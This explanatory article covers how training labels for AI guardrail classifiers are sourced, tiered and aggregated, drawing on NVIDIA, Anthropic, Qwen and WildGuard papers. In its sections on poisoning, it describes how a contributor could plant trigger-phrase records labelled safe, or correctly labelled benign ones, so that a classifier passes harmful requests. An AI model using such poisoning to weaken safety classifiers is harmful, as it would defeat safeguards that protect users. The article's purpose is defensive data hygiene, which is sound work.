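# Provenance tiers and promotion rules for safety-critical training data

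## Guardrail classifiers and where their labels come from

A guardrail classifier is a model that predicts whether a prompt or an answer breaks a safety policy, so that the surrounding system can block it or send it for review. It checks what users send to a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT), what that model replies, or both. Developers train the classifier on records, each of which is a piece of text, sometimes with an image, plus a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". The classifier learns to assign such labels to new text.

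Labels for training guardrail classifiers vary widely in how much trust they deserve. Some come from several people who read the text against a written policy. Others are predicted by a second model, and for some records nobody has settled what the right label would be. One way to track these differences is to sort the records into provenance tiers, which group training records by how well their origin and label are supported.

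### What the classifier reads and returns

Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator, a small open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has a fairly typical interface. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible inputs: a user's message with an optional image, the assistant's response, and a custom policy in free text. The model returns "safe" or "unsafe" for the message and for the response, and can list the categories of harm. According to NVIDIA's public description of the model, *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, it can also write a short line of reasoning before the verdict when given a custom policy.

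*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller model from Fastino Labs that judges safety, refusal, 14 categories of harm and 11 kinds of jailbreak (a prompt worded to get round a model's safeguards) in a single pass. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the guardrails that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls constitutional classifiers. One classifier reads the prompt, and another scores the answer word by word as Claude writes it and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold.

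A safety policy is a written statement of what the system may and may not help with. Anthropic's announcement of its method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) includes the guidelines that annotators followed for IBM's guardrail models. These list six kinds of unsafe content, from bias to unethical behaviour, and add anything "unsafe by common-sense", which leaves much to the annotator's judgement.

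Whether a label is correct depends on the policy it was made under. In the chemical-weapons policy that Sharma and colleagues publish, building a bomb and hacking into hospitals count as *harmless* content, because the classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons. The same requests would count as unsafe under Nemotron 3.5's list of harms, which includes violence, malware and criminal planning. Labels copied from one project to the other without their policy will include errors, even if the annotators made no mistakes.

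### Two kinds of error

A classifier makes a false negative when it passes harmful content and a false positive when it flags harmless content. The two errors harm different people. Sharma and colleagues worry about false negatives that would let someone without expertise extract reliable, detailed help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. A few such misses could matter a great deal. A single false positive might only leave a student without an answer to a homework question, but harmless requests make up nearly all traffic, so even a low false positive rate affects many people.

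Anthropic's first prototype prioritized robustness and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The next version added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or roughly 3,800 refusals per million conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic. Overall rates like these don't show which users are affected most. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test and 26% from a much harder science test, so working chemists would have been wrongly flagged far more often than the overall figure suggests.

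Developers can move a classifier's threshold to trade false positives against false negatives, and they can also change the consequences of an error. In Anthropic's newer system, a first classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager. A false positive at the first stage leads to some extra computation, which the user may not notice.

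### Where labels come from

Reviewers who know the policy or the subject well produce the best-supported labels, at the highest cost. Singh and colleagues note that safety labelling requires specialised judgment and costs substantially more per example than ordinary language annotation. Expense is probably why Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, reserved their most careful review for the test set of their open guardrail. Three annotators judged each of 1,725 prompt-and-answer pairs. The researchers dropped any pair on which no two annotators agreed, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on the rest, and manually checked the pairs where GPT-4 and the annotators differed.

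Crowd annotation, in which a project pays general annotators to apply written guidelines, costs less and lets several people judge the same text, but they often disagree. On WildGuard's test set, annotator agreement was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful answers, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of about 74% on an NVIDIA dataset with at least three annotations per item, but it uses a different measure, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Human annotation alone is therefore not enough to make a label trusted.

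Some labels come from the majority judgment of several language models. The annotators for Aegis 2.0 judged whole conversations, so their labels didn't show whether an unsafe conversation contained a harmful answer or only a harmful question that the model had refused. Ghosh and colleagues had three language models label the answers in those conversations and took the majority label. They chose this combination of models for how closely its labels matched those of the WildGuard model, which was trained largely on GPT-4's output. The resulting labels are therefore several steps removed from human judgment. Rao and colleagues did check GPT-4 against people. On 500 items, it matched the annotators' majority vote 92% of the time for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful answers. Some of the disagreement on harmful answers must be human error, given how little the annotators agreed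 among themselves on that task.

Labeling by rule is even cheaper. For instance, a rule can mark an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase from a list. In Rao and colleagues' tests, a keyword detector got an F1 score of 71 on this task, compared with 98 for GPT-4. F1 is a measure out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms.

Developers can choose the label for synthetic data before generating the text. They ask a model to write a harmful request of a named type, then label the output "harmful" based on the prompt. This works as long as the model follows the instruction. Rao and colleagues instructed models to write answers that either refused or complied, then used GPT-4 to find the answers that hadn't followed the instruction and recategorised them.

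Finally, a dataset can inherit labels from an older one. WildGuard's training data includes 9,491 prompts that annotators had written for earlier safety datasets, and Rao and colleagues judged that these needed no further filtering or audit. A dataset can also reuse the text without the label. Ghosh and colleagues drew prompts from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset that WildGuard also uses, and collected new labels for them, as did Padhi and colleagues. The same prompt may therefore appear in all three collections, with a separately made label in each.

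### What current systems train on

Real systems mix these sources. Singh and colleagues count six source types in Nemotron 3.5's training mixture, and their breakdown of the released data lists five. (Licensing and privacy rules kept some of the training data back, which may account for the difference.)

| Source in Nemotron 3.5 | What it holds | What stands behind the label |
|---|---|---|
| Human-annotated images and prompts | English records with translations, 12 languages in all | One in-house annotator, a quality check, and a random audit of 10% |
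| Nemotron Safety Guard Dataset v3 | Safety text in 12 languages | An earlier NVIDIA guardrail, plus a consistency filter |
| Nemotron VLM Dataset v2 | Ordinary documents, charts and diagrams | The whole source counts as safe |
| CantTalkAboutThis | Policies paired with verdicts, from fields such as health care and finance | A mix of human and automated work |
| Synthetic generation | Jailbreak variants, rare violations, refusals | The generation pipeline |

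The human-annotated part also contains text written by models. In two of the three project set-ups, the annotator wrote the prompt with a category of harm in mind. Three vision-language models then produced a candidate answer, and the same annotator labelled all of it. When the quality check flagged a label, the record went back to that person for correction. Another model supplied the reasoning attached to each record. A single record may therefore contain a human label and a machine-written answer and rationale, and these do not all deserve the same trust.

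For the multilingual text, *CultureGuard* (2025) describes a pipeline that adapts English records to other cultures, translates them, and keeps only those whose safety label stays consistent. An earlier NVIDIA guardrail labels the English text, so any blind spot in that model can pass into its successor. NVIDIA's description of a related guardrail, *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, lists the collection method for CantTalkAboutThis as "Hybrid: Human, Automated". A developer cannot tell from this which records a person has checked.

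GLiGuard takes its safety and refusal labels from WildGuard's training set and its harm categories from a model. Zaratiana and colleagues call the WildGuard labels human-annotated, but Rao and colleagues' own account of the dataset contradicts this. By their counts, about 87% of the 86,759 records are synthetic, with labels from the generation step, GPT-4, or both. Another 2% are real user prompts labelled by OpenAI's automated moderation service, and the remaining 11% are prompts from earlier annotator-written datasets. Ghosh and colleagues, comparing public datasets, also mark WildGuard's training set as not human-labelled. A developer who relied on GLiGuard's description would overrate most of the data.

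Zaratiana and colleagues then added the harm categories. They gave GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, each unsafe item with its safety label and had it pick one of the 14 categories. They labeled safe items "benign" by rule, without running a model on them. This saves money, but errors in the safety labels carry over into the categories. GPT-4.1 has to find a harm category for any harmless prompt mislabeled "unsafe", and the rule marks any harmful prompt mislabeled "safe" as "benign".

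The categories also affect GLiGuard's final verdict, since by default a predicted harm category can change "safe" to "unsafe". Adding that override raised F1 by 4.3 points on a set of plainly dangerous prompts and lowered it by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where borderline cases are more common. Zaratiana and colleagues describe the category labels as weak supervision.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers rely mostly on labels fixed by construction. The "constitution" is a policy with two lists, one of harmful kinds of content and one of harmless kinds. A version of Claude without safety training writes prompts and answers for each kind, and a second model filters out accidental refusals. Further steps translate and paraphrase the texts or recast them as known jailbreaks, on the assumption that the original label still applies. Outside contractors supply a separate pool of benign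 queries. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, adding the data made from the harmless list improved robustness by over 40% compared with training on the benign pool but not that data.

Constructed labels can be wrong for queries near the boundary between benign and forbidden. Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new attacks and matching "benign" queries. In early experiments, many of these benign queries were too close to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier, so the researchers left this source out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues kept the synthetic method but added a step. To train a low-compute classifier on Claude's internal activations, they replaced the constructed labels with scores from an existing constitutional classifier. They found similar performance with either kind of label.

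### Tiers, noise and poisoning

A *trusted record* has a known origin and a label that qualified reviewers have checked under a stated policy. WildGuard's test items nearly meet this standard. A *weakly labelled record* takes its label from a cheap and fallible source, such as a rule, another model or a single annotator. The harm categories assigned by GPT-4.1 are weak labels of this kind.

An *unresolved record* has a label that is disputed, depends on missing context, or is still undecided. Zaratiana and colleagues found one in a benchmark built from Aegis 2.0. The line "Yes, that is the one" had been cut from a longer conversation and marked unsafe, but nobody can judge it without the earlier turns. Some datasets and guardrails already have labels for doubtful cases. Aegis 2.0 let annotators choose "Needs Caution", and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guardrail with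 a "controversial" class that counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Neither label is quite the same as an unresolved tier, because a reviewer can be sure that a request is borderline.

*Promotion* moves a record or a batch to a higher tier based on stated evidence, and *demotion* moves it to a lower one. If qualified reviewers confirm a category that GPT-4.1 assigned under the written policy, there is a case for promoting that label. A batch that entered as human-labelled but turns out to contain GPT-4's labels should be demoted. Discovering where the labels came from requires *lineage*, which is a record of the data's sources, labelling steps and transformations, in order, and of the models trained on it.

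This three-tier scheme combines ideas from separate bodies of research on label noise, data poisoning, and weak supervision, which studies how to learn from many cheap labels. The scheme is not an agreed standard, and no published standard appears to define such tiers for guardrail data.

*Label noise* means wrong labels that arise without intent to harm the classifier. One benchmark in Zaratiana and colleagues' error analysis labels "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe, presumably because an annotator was tired or read it as a joke. *Data poisoning* means records that someone inserts or alters to change what the trained model does. For example, a contributor to a public dataset might add a few hundred requests for weapon recipes, all labelled safe and all containing the same odd phrase, so that the trained classifier will pass any request containing that phrase. A spot check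 that is good at finding annotators' mistakes may miss these records, because the contributor can choose how many to add and how ordinary to make them look.

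## Sorting records into trusted, weakly labelled and unresolved

To place a record in a tier, a developer needs to know how strong the evidence for its label is and who controlled the record before it entered the dataset. A record can have strong evidence for its label but come from an unknown source, as when three careful reviewers agree about a text that a stranger uploaded. Conversely, a prompt from the developer's own staff may have been labelled only by a keyword rule.

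### Entry criteria

The criteria below are inferences from the definitions of the tiers, from computer security, and from how researchers build careful test sets.

A record is trusted if the developer knows where it came from and can rule out later unauthorised changes, and if qualified reviewers have checked its label under a stated policy. The reviewers must also have seen everything the policy asks them to judge, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. Two reviewers are better than one, provided that someone resolves their disagreements.

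*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to this standard for labels with FlexBench, a test set of 4,000 prompts and answers. A language model proposed a category and a severity for each item, trained annotators corrected the proposals in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled the remaining differences. Starting from the model's proposals raised output from about 25 items per annotator-hour to 90. The proposals may also have swayed the annotators, although they often overruled the model, whose labels matched theirs on only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of answers.

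The weakly labelled tier has looser requirements than the trusted tier. The developer must know which rule, model or annotator produced a label, because otherwise they can't estimate how often such labels are wrong. If the source is unknown, it is safer to ignore the label and treat the record as unresolved.

Undecided records go in the unresolved tier, along with records that reviewers disagree about or cannot judge from the text they have. Each record should include the reason it is there, because a missing conversation and a badly worded policy need different remedies.

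### Why control is a separate question

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, gives reasons to care about control even when the content looks fine. It describes datasets that are lists of web links. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and change what the link returns. Buying enough domains to poison such a dataset often costs about $1,000, and for one image dataset it cost as little as $60. The guidance also warns of subtle edits that "appear valid to human reviewers" but affect what a model learns, and good labels don't protect against these edits.

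Good control doesn't make a label correct either. The same guidance recommends content credentials, signed metadata about a file's origin and edits, but cautions that they don't establish whether the content is true. Four invented records show how the answers combine.

| Record | Evidence for the label | Who controlled it | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A staff member's question about growing a dangerous bacterium | Two biologists agree on "unsafe" under the current policy | The developer, throughout | Trusted |
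| A model's answer from a public dataset | Majority vote of three language models | A known publisher, with a file that matches the published original | Weakly labelled |
| A harmless cooking question from a public upload form | Three qualified reviewers agree on "safe" | An unknown uploader | Weakly labelled, with the origin flagged |
| "Do it the way we discussed", from a support log | Reviewers split, and the earlier turns are missing | The developer, throughout | Unresolved |

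The cooking question is the hardest to sort. Its label is probably better than most labels in a typical project's trusted tier, so "weakly labelled" describes it poorly. But suppose the uploader sent 300 such questions, all containing the same unusual phrase. The classifier could learn that the phrase signals safety. This is the poisoning trick described earlier, except that every label is right, so reviewers who looked at the questions one at a time would have no reason to object.

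The doubt is about where the upload came from, so more reviewers wouldn't fix it. The developer could keep the upload out of the trusted tier and have staff write a new question on the same topic without copying the old wording. A dataset should store both how reliable a record's label is and where the record came from, even if the training code reads only a single tier. Otherwise somebody will see a weakly labelled record, pay for another round of labelling, and promote it without having learned anything about its origin.

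### Derived records and the inheritance rule

Much guardrail data is made from other guardrail data. For example, Singh and colleagues translated their human-labelled English records for Nemotron 3.5 and kept the original labels, although the annotators had never read the translations.

Under the inheritance rule, a paraphrase, translation or synthetic variant ranks no higher than its least trusted input until somebody checks it again. If unresolved records count as 0, weakly labelled ones as 1 and trusted ones as 2, the new record's tier is the lowest value among its inputs, including the model that produced it. If an unchecked model translates a trusted English prompt, the translation is therefore weakly labelled.

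The rule has a precedent in computer security. Kenneth Biba proposed an integrity model in 1977, and lecture slides from Purdue University describe its "low-water mark" version. When a program *s* reads an object *o*, the program's integrity level becomes min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)), and the same rule applies to any object the program later modifies. Low integrity can therefore spread from inputs to outputs, but processing never raises an integrity level.

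Taking a minimum only makes sense if the levels have a single ranking, and label evidence and control don't. *Filament* (2026), a paper on tracking information flow in Rust programs, uses a structure that suits them better. Its four labels form a diamond, with one at the bottom, A and B side by side in the middle, and AB at the top. Combining data marked A with data marked B gives AB, the least restrictive label that covers both. For training records, A could mean "weak label" and B could mean "unknown origin". A synthetic conversation built from one record of each kind would then have both defects, and relabelling it would fix only the weak label.

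The main argument for inheritance is that transforming a record can easily make its label wrong and seldom adds evidence that the label is right. *Shieldstral* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite safe texts into unsafe ones that fit a chosen category of harm. That change of label is deliberate, but a paraphrase could change the correct label by accident, for instance by dropping the word "fictional" from a novelist's question about a fictional poison.

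Rewriting isn't a dependable way to clean poisoned data either. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that rewriting web text removed cruder kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. However, *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that text generated by a poisoned model rarely contains the poison, even at a poisoning rate of 40%, though it also presents an attack designed to spread through synthetic data. Both studies concern general language models, so applying their findings to guardrail data is an inference.

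*Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts training data for language models into five levels. Raw web dumps are L0, filtered text is L1, selected high-quality text is L2, and rewritten and synthetic text is L3. Models trained on L3 text did better. These levels measure how much a model can learn from the text, which is why the high rank of L3 only appears to contradict the rule. Rewriting can make a rambling web page clear without establishing whether the page was trustworthy. The top level, L4, requires somebody to verify the facts, which is much closer to what promotion to a trusted tier should mean.

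A more serious objection is the amount of rechecking required. Levels that can only fall will end up low, so a project that translates everything would have to recheck nearly all its data. The Purdue slides also describe Biba's alternative "ring" policy, which keeps levels fixed and relies on programs to correctly process what they read. A developer who lets translations keep the tier of the original is in effect following the ring policy. That seems reasonable if tests show that the translation model rarely changes labels in the languages concerned, but much less reasonable if nobody has tested the model on threats, slang or slurs.

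Reviewers can recheck a batch without reading every record. For their guardrail, the Qwen Team at Alibaba translated records into 15 additional languages. They screened the translations for mixed languages, had a model judge them, and reviewed a random sample by hand. Only the manual review involves human judgement, so it is the natural basis for restoring a batch of translations to the tier of the original records.

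### Why a label stays unresolved

Some texts are ambiguous even with all their context. "How do I make my ex disappear?" could be a question about social media or a threat, and the person asking may have intended both readings. Other texts would be clear if the record included the previous message or the image they refer to. In a third group, the text is clear but the policies conflict. Instructions for building a bomb are harmless under Anthropic's chemical-weapons policy and unsafe under NVIDIA's list, as the previous section noted.

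Labels can also conflict because annotators read the same policy differently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give the example of a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't say whether it covers quotation for teaching. They distinguish this kind of ambiguity from value pluralism, where annotators disagree about what is harmful, and from operational failure, where an annotator misunderstood the task. The boundary between ambiguity and value pluralism is blurry, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Operational failures don't belong in the unresolved tier. If an annotator judged the prompt when asked to judge the answer, the remedy is to relabel the record.

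Majority voting treats a two-to-one split the same way whether the dissenting annotator made a mistake, read the policy differently or comes from a community that the text insults. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn. It also notes that the causes of disagreement interact, for example when ambiguous wording divides annotators along group lines.

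In the label audit for *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image guardrails, reviewers judged whether each recorded answer was reasonable given the image and the policy. If it wasn't, they chose the cause from a list that included a wrong label, an ambiguous policy and an image problem. They found 95% of labels acceptable. People who answered the same questions without seeing the labels scored 88% to 90%, so reviewers can find an answer reasonable even when a sizeable minority of people would miss it.

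Oesterling and colleagues infer the cause from annotators' past labels. They reduce each text to a few concepts from a list of 483, such as ammunition, and fit a simple model for each annotator that predicts "safe" unless enough worrying concepts appear. Comparing these models shows which concepts influence each annotator. The models predicted the labels of language-model annotators with over 80% accuracy, which is enough to suggest where a policy needs clarifying but not to decide how individual records should be labelled.

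### Treatments for unresolved records

Holding a record out of training is the simplest treatment, and the right default while nobody knows why people disagree about it. But disputed records tend to be the ones nearest the decision boundary, where a classifier has most to learn. Without them, it is trained on clear threats and clear small talk, and isn't exposed to the cases in between until it is in use. If the test set leaves them out too, the problem won't show up in the scores.

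This objection is a strong argument against deleting hard cases but a weaker one against holding them out temporarily. A record near the boundary helps only if its label is correct, which is why Anthropic's researchers left out their noisy near-boundary queries. A specialist could correctly label many hard cases. The best use of a limited review budget is probably to send those to specialists first and keep the rest as a separate test slice to measure how the classifier behaves on disputed text.

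When a record is missing context, someone should look for it. The original log might show what "Do it the way we discussed" refers to, but adding more annotators won't settle it. If the context can't be recovered, the record should stay out of training, because any label would teach the classifier to guess.

For text that really is ambiguous, a developer can train on label probabilities. If two of three reviewers choose "unsafe", the target becomes *q* = 2/3 instead of 1. The usual loss for a predicted probability *p* is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so training moves the classifier's prediction toward the reviewers' split. Three reviewers give only a crude estimate of *q*, though. The method also fails when half the labels come from a strict policy and half from a loose one, because the classifier learns a probability of 0.5 for text on which they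 disagree, which is useless under either policy.

A third class for borderline content postpones the decision to block or allow it. Ghosh and colleagues added "Needs Caution" to Aegis 2.0 partly so that each system could make that decision according to its purpose. Ding and colleagues take this further with FlexGuard, a guardrail that gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100. A strict deployment flags anything from 20 up, a moderate one from 40 and a loose one from 60. The score measures severity, which is different from label probability, since reviewers can be quite certain that a text is mildly harmful.

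FlexGuard's training scores are weak labels. A language model assigned them using a written rubric, and the researchers then rescaled them to match each record's existing safe or unsafe label. The researchers call the existing labels "coarse but reliable", but those labels came from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard, and most of WildGuard's training labels came from machines. If the range for safe records ran from 0 to 40, a dangerous prompt with a raw score of 90 and a mistaken "safe" label would end up at 36. Rescaling still improved overall agreement with human annotators, so most of the existing labels were presumably right.

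When labels conflict because policies differ, the most direct treatment is to include the policy in the record. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on records that each contained a policy, a text and the label the policy gives that text. For each area of harm, they wrote about 15 to 25 policies, starting with a moderate one, followed by stricter and looser versions and versions with small changes to the definitions. The same text therefore appears with opposite labels, and the model can only get both right by using the policy. On hate speech, with texts and policies that were not in its training data, the model had an F1 score of 91, against 87 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

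This works only if the policy gives a definite answer. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each draft policy, then used an automated tool to label the same texts under both wordings. They examined the texts whose labels differed, revised the draft, and repeated this until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. Some subjective categories may never reach that level, and the model scored only 73 on harassment. People reviewed only the texts whose labels differed, so most of the training labels are weak by the criteria above, even though the policies are unusually clear.

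Naming a policy also doesn't help if the classifier doesn't follow it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested Llama Guard, a guardrail from Meta, with the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard often passed insults and profanity that the policy explicitly counts as rude, while Llama 4, a general model from the same family, followed the policy. Guardrails with built-in categories also differ a lot in what they cover. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) counts 14 hazard categories in Llama Guard 3 and four in Google's ShieldGemma. For models like these, a developer with conflicting labels has to choose one policy and relabel the data to fit.

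### How Qwen3Guard builds its "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard is the most fully described attempt to add a third class at scale. This class, "controversial", covers content whose harmfulness depends on context or is disputed across applications. The Qwen Team had over 1.19 million training samples, some annotated by people and some synthetic, but few were controversial, so they used models to find more.

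Their method relies on the fact that the mix of training examples changes how cautious a classifier is. The team split the data into two halves, A and B. On A they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that a strict model leaned towards "unsafe" and a loose one towards "safe". Both models then labelled B. Samples they agreed on kept an ordinary label, and samples they disagreed on were labelled controversial. The team then trained a new pair on B to label A. They used separate halves because a model can memorise the labels it trained on, and would then repeat them instead of classifying the text itself.

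The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is inconsistent about which mix of examples produces which model. It first reports that doubling the share of safe examples makes a model more permissive, as one would expect, but then describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples. One of these statements is presumably a mistake, but the outcome is the same either way, since each half of the data gets one cautious and one permissive judge.

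The team then split the data in two again for a step they call label distillation. Models trained on one part corrected the labels of the other, with the larger Qwen3-32B as a teacher. For the 4-billion-parameter guardrail, average F1 on prompts rose by 0.47 points in strict mode, where controversial content counts as unsafe, and by 1.10 in loose mode, where it counts as safe. The strict-mode gain comes entirely from ToxicChat, one of the seven benchmarks. The small rises and falls on the other six cancel out.

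The effect of the third class is clearest in the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on prompts. The two columns differ only in how controversial content is treated.

| Benchmark | F1, strict mode | F1, loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (real conversations with a chatbot) | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation benchmark | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis (the predecessor of Aegis 2.0) | 91.4 | 76.0 |

Counting borderline prompts as safe instead of unsafe raises the score on ToxicChat by 13.9 points and lowers it on Aegis by 15.4. ToxicChat's annotators evidently labelled most such prompts safe, while Aegis's annotators labelled most of them unsafe. Some of the gap could come from the prompts, as borderline prompts in Aegis may be worse, but swings this large in opposite directions are hard to explain without a difference in labelling policy. A version of the 4-billion-parameter model with no controversial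 (borderline) class scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis, both between the scores for the two ways of counting borderline prompts. A classifier with only two labels has to apply one compromise to both datasets, and it fits neither well.

A developer who pools ToxicChat and Aegis and treats their disagreements as annotators' mistakes will change many labels that were right under their own dataset's policy. The datasets disagree less about answers than about prompts. The Qwen Team suggests that some datasets allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others flag them so they can be blocked before the model answers.

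The headline results somewhat overstate how well the method works. Qwen3Guard's average of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever mode scored better on each benchmark, which a developer couldn't know in advance. Either mode alone averages about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival guardrail, PolyGuard. Ding and colleagues also found that Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2% between the strict and loose settings of FlexBench, even after they tuned thresholds for each setting.

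Qwen3Guard's method also leaves the reason for each controversial label unknown. The label marks text that two models, trained on different data mixes, classified differently. The cause could be ambiguous text, missing context, or training data that combined several policies. No person needs to have judged the text controversial. By the criteria above, such a record is *weakly labelled* as controversial. If a reviewer then finds that a turn of the conversation is missing, the record should move to the unresolved tier.

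### Separate stores and separate splits

It is safer to keep each tier in its own store, with its own write permissions, than to record the tier as a column in a shared table. Anyone who can edit a record in a shared table can also promote it, by accident or on purpose. Import jobs, scrapers and labelling models write to the weakly labelled store. Only a review process with named approvers can write to the trusted store. Training jobs can read both stores but not change them, and should have to request unresolved records explicitly.

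Keeping trusted records separate follows old practice in security. *Integrity Policies* (2009), a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, lists the requirement that programmers develop and test on a separate system and receive real data only through a special process. Biba's model similarly lets a less trusted program read more trusted data but not write to it. A paraphrasing model may therefore read trusted prompts, but its output goes to the weakly labelled store. The NSA advises saving each lasting change to a data item as a new entry and documenting the change. Under this practice, a paraphrase never overwrites the original.

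The guidance also calls for training, development and evaluation sets that don't overlap, which is harder to achieve when some records are versions of others. Suppose a developer has every prompt in 12 languages and independently assigns each version at random, with a 90% chance of going to training and a 10% chance of going to testing. The chance that all 12 versions end up in the same set is 0.9¹² + 0.1¹², or about 28%. About 72% of prompts would therefore appear in both sets, and the test would partly measure whether the classifier has memorized a prompt from another language.

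Removing exact duplicates doesn't stop related records from ending up on both sides of a split. Ding and colleagues used exact text matching to keep repeated items out of their splits, but this misses translations and paraphrases. A developer should group each original with all its variants and with other turns from the same conversation, then assign whole groups to one side. If a classifier reads policies, those should be kept separate too. Chakrabarti and colleagues held back both texts and policy versions for their test. Splits used for relabelling have the same problem. If the English version of a prompt were in one of Qwen3Guard's halves and the Korean version in the other, the models judging the Korean text would already have trained on the English version's label, so their agreement with that label would be weaker evidence that it was right.

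## Estimating how accurate weak labels are

A weak label is more useful when the developer knows roughly how often its source is wrong. Comparing the source's labels with the right answers would show this, but nobody has checked most weakly labelled records. Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, mainly by looking at how often different labellers agree about the same records. Agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the labellers' mistakes are independent, and language models' mistakes often aren't.

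### Combining three votes

Majority vote gives each record the label that most labellers chose. It doesn't require an estimate of any labeller's accuracy, but it gives a careful expert no more weight than a crude keyword rule.

Suppose three labellers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on harmful and safe prompts alike, and err independently. They vote harmful, safe and safe, so the majority label is "safe". Bayes' rule also takes their accuracies into account. The first labeller is nine times as likely to vote "harmful" on a harmful prompt as on a safe one (0.9 against 0.1), so that vote multiplies the odds of harm by 9. The second vote divides the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the third divides them by 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. If harmful and safe prompts are equally common, the odds start at 1 and end at 9/(4 × 2.33) ≈ 0.96, a probability of about 0.49, because the first labeller's vote almost balances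 the other two.

If only 5% of prompts are harmful, which is closer to the rate in ordinary traffic, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same three votes give a probability of about 0.05. A developer who assumes even odds and then labels ordinary traffic will get probabilities that are far too high.

Now suppose the second and third labellers are the same language model with two prompts, and they always agree. They must then have the same accuracy, which we assume is 0.8. The third vote adds no information, so with even prior odds, the odds of harm are 9/4 = 2.25 and the probability is about 0.69. The more likely label has changed from safe to harmful, although the votes are the same as before.

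| Probability of harm after the votes harmful, safe, safe | Half of prompts harmful | 5% of prompts harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent labellers | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Second and third count as one | 0.69 | 0.11 |

Majority vote is also less accurate when labellers are not independent. With independent labellers, it is right 90.2% of the time, barely better than the first labeller alone. If the second and third always agree, they outvote the first whenever it disagrees with them, and the majority is right only 80% of the time.

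### The Dawid-Skene model

The example assumed the accuracies were known. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them without knowing the right answers. They were interested in patient records, where the "true" response is often unavailable.

A labeller's accuracy can be estimated from agreement rates alone. For a labeller with accuracy *a*, let *e* = 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for a coin-flipper and 1 for a perfect labeller. If two labellers err independently, twice their agreement rate minus one equals *e*₁*e*₂. The three labellers in the example would agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of records (first with second, first with third, second with third), which gives products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then *e*₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *e*₁ = 0.8 and the first labeller's accuracy is 0.9. The method also has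 to assume that labellers are better than chance, because *e*₁ = −0.8 fits equally well.

Real labellers are usually better at one class than the other. The Dawid-Skene model therefore gives each labeller a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often they choose each label for each true class. It then alternates between two steps, usually starting from the majority labels:

1. Using the current labels, estimate how common each class is and fill in each labeller's confusion matrix.
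2. Using those estimates, recompute the probability of each class for every record with Bayes' rule, as in the example.

The procedure repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for language models as labellers. For a record with votes *v*₁, *v*₂, …, the probability of class *k* is proportional to π(*k*) × θ₁(*v*₁ | *k*) × θ₂(*v*₂ | *k*) × …, where π(*k*) is the share of records in class *k* and θ₁(*v*₁ | *k*) is the chance that the first labeller votes *v*₁ on a record in that class. When the procedure repeats the first step, it counts the record from the example as 0.49 of a harmful record and 0.51 of a safe one.

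With two classes, at least three labellers are needed to estimate accuracy from their votes alone. Three labellers' votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers, and the model has seven unknowns (the class share, plus two error rates for each labeller). Two labellers provide only three numbers for five unknowns, so many different pairs of accuracies fit the votes equally well.

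Multiplying the θ terms is valid only if the labellers' votes are independent once the true class is known. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of these methods, notes that this assumption makes Dawid-Skene a naive Bayes model.

### Data programming and Snorkel

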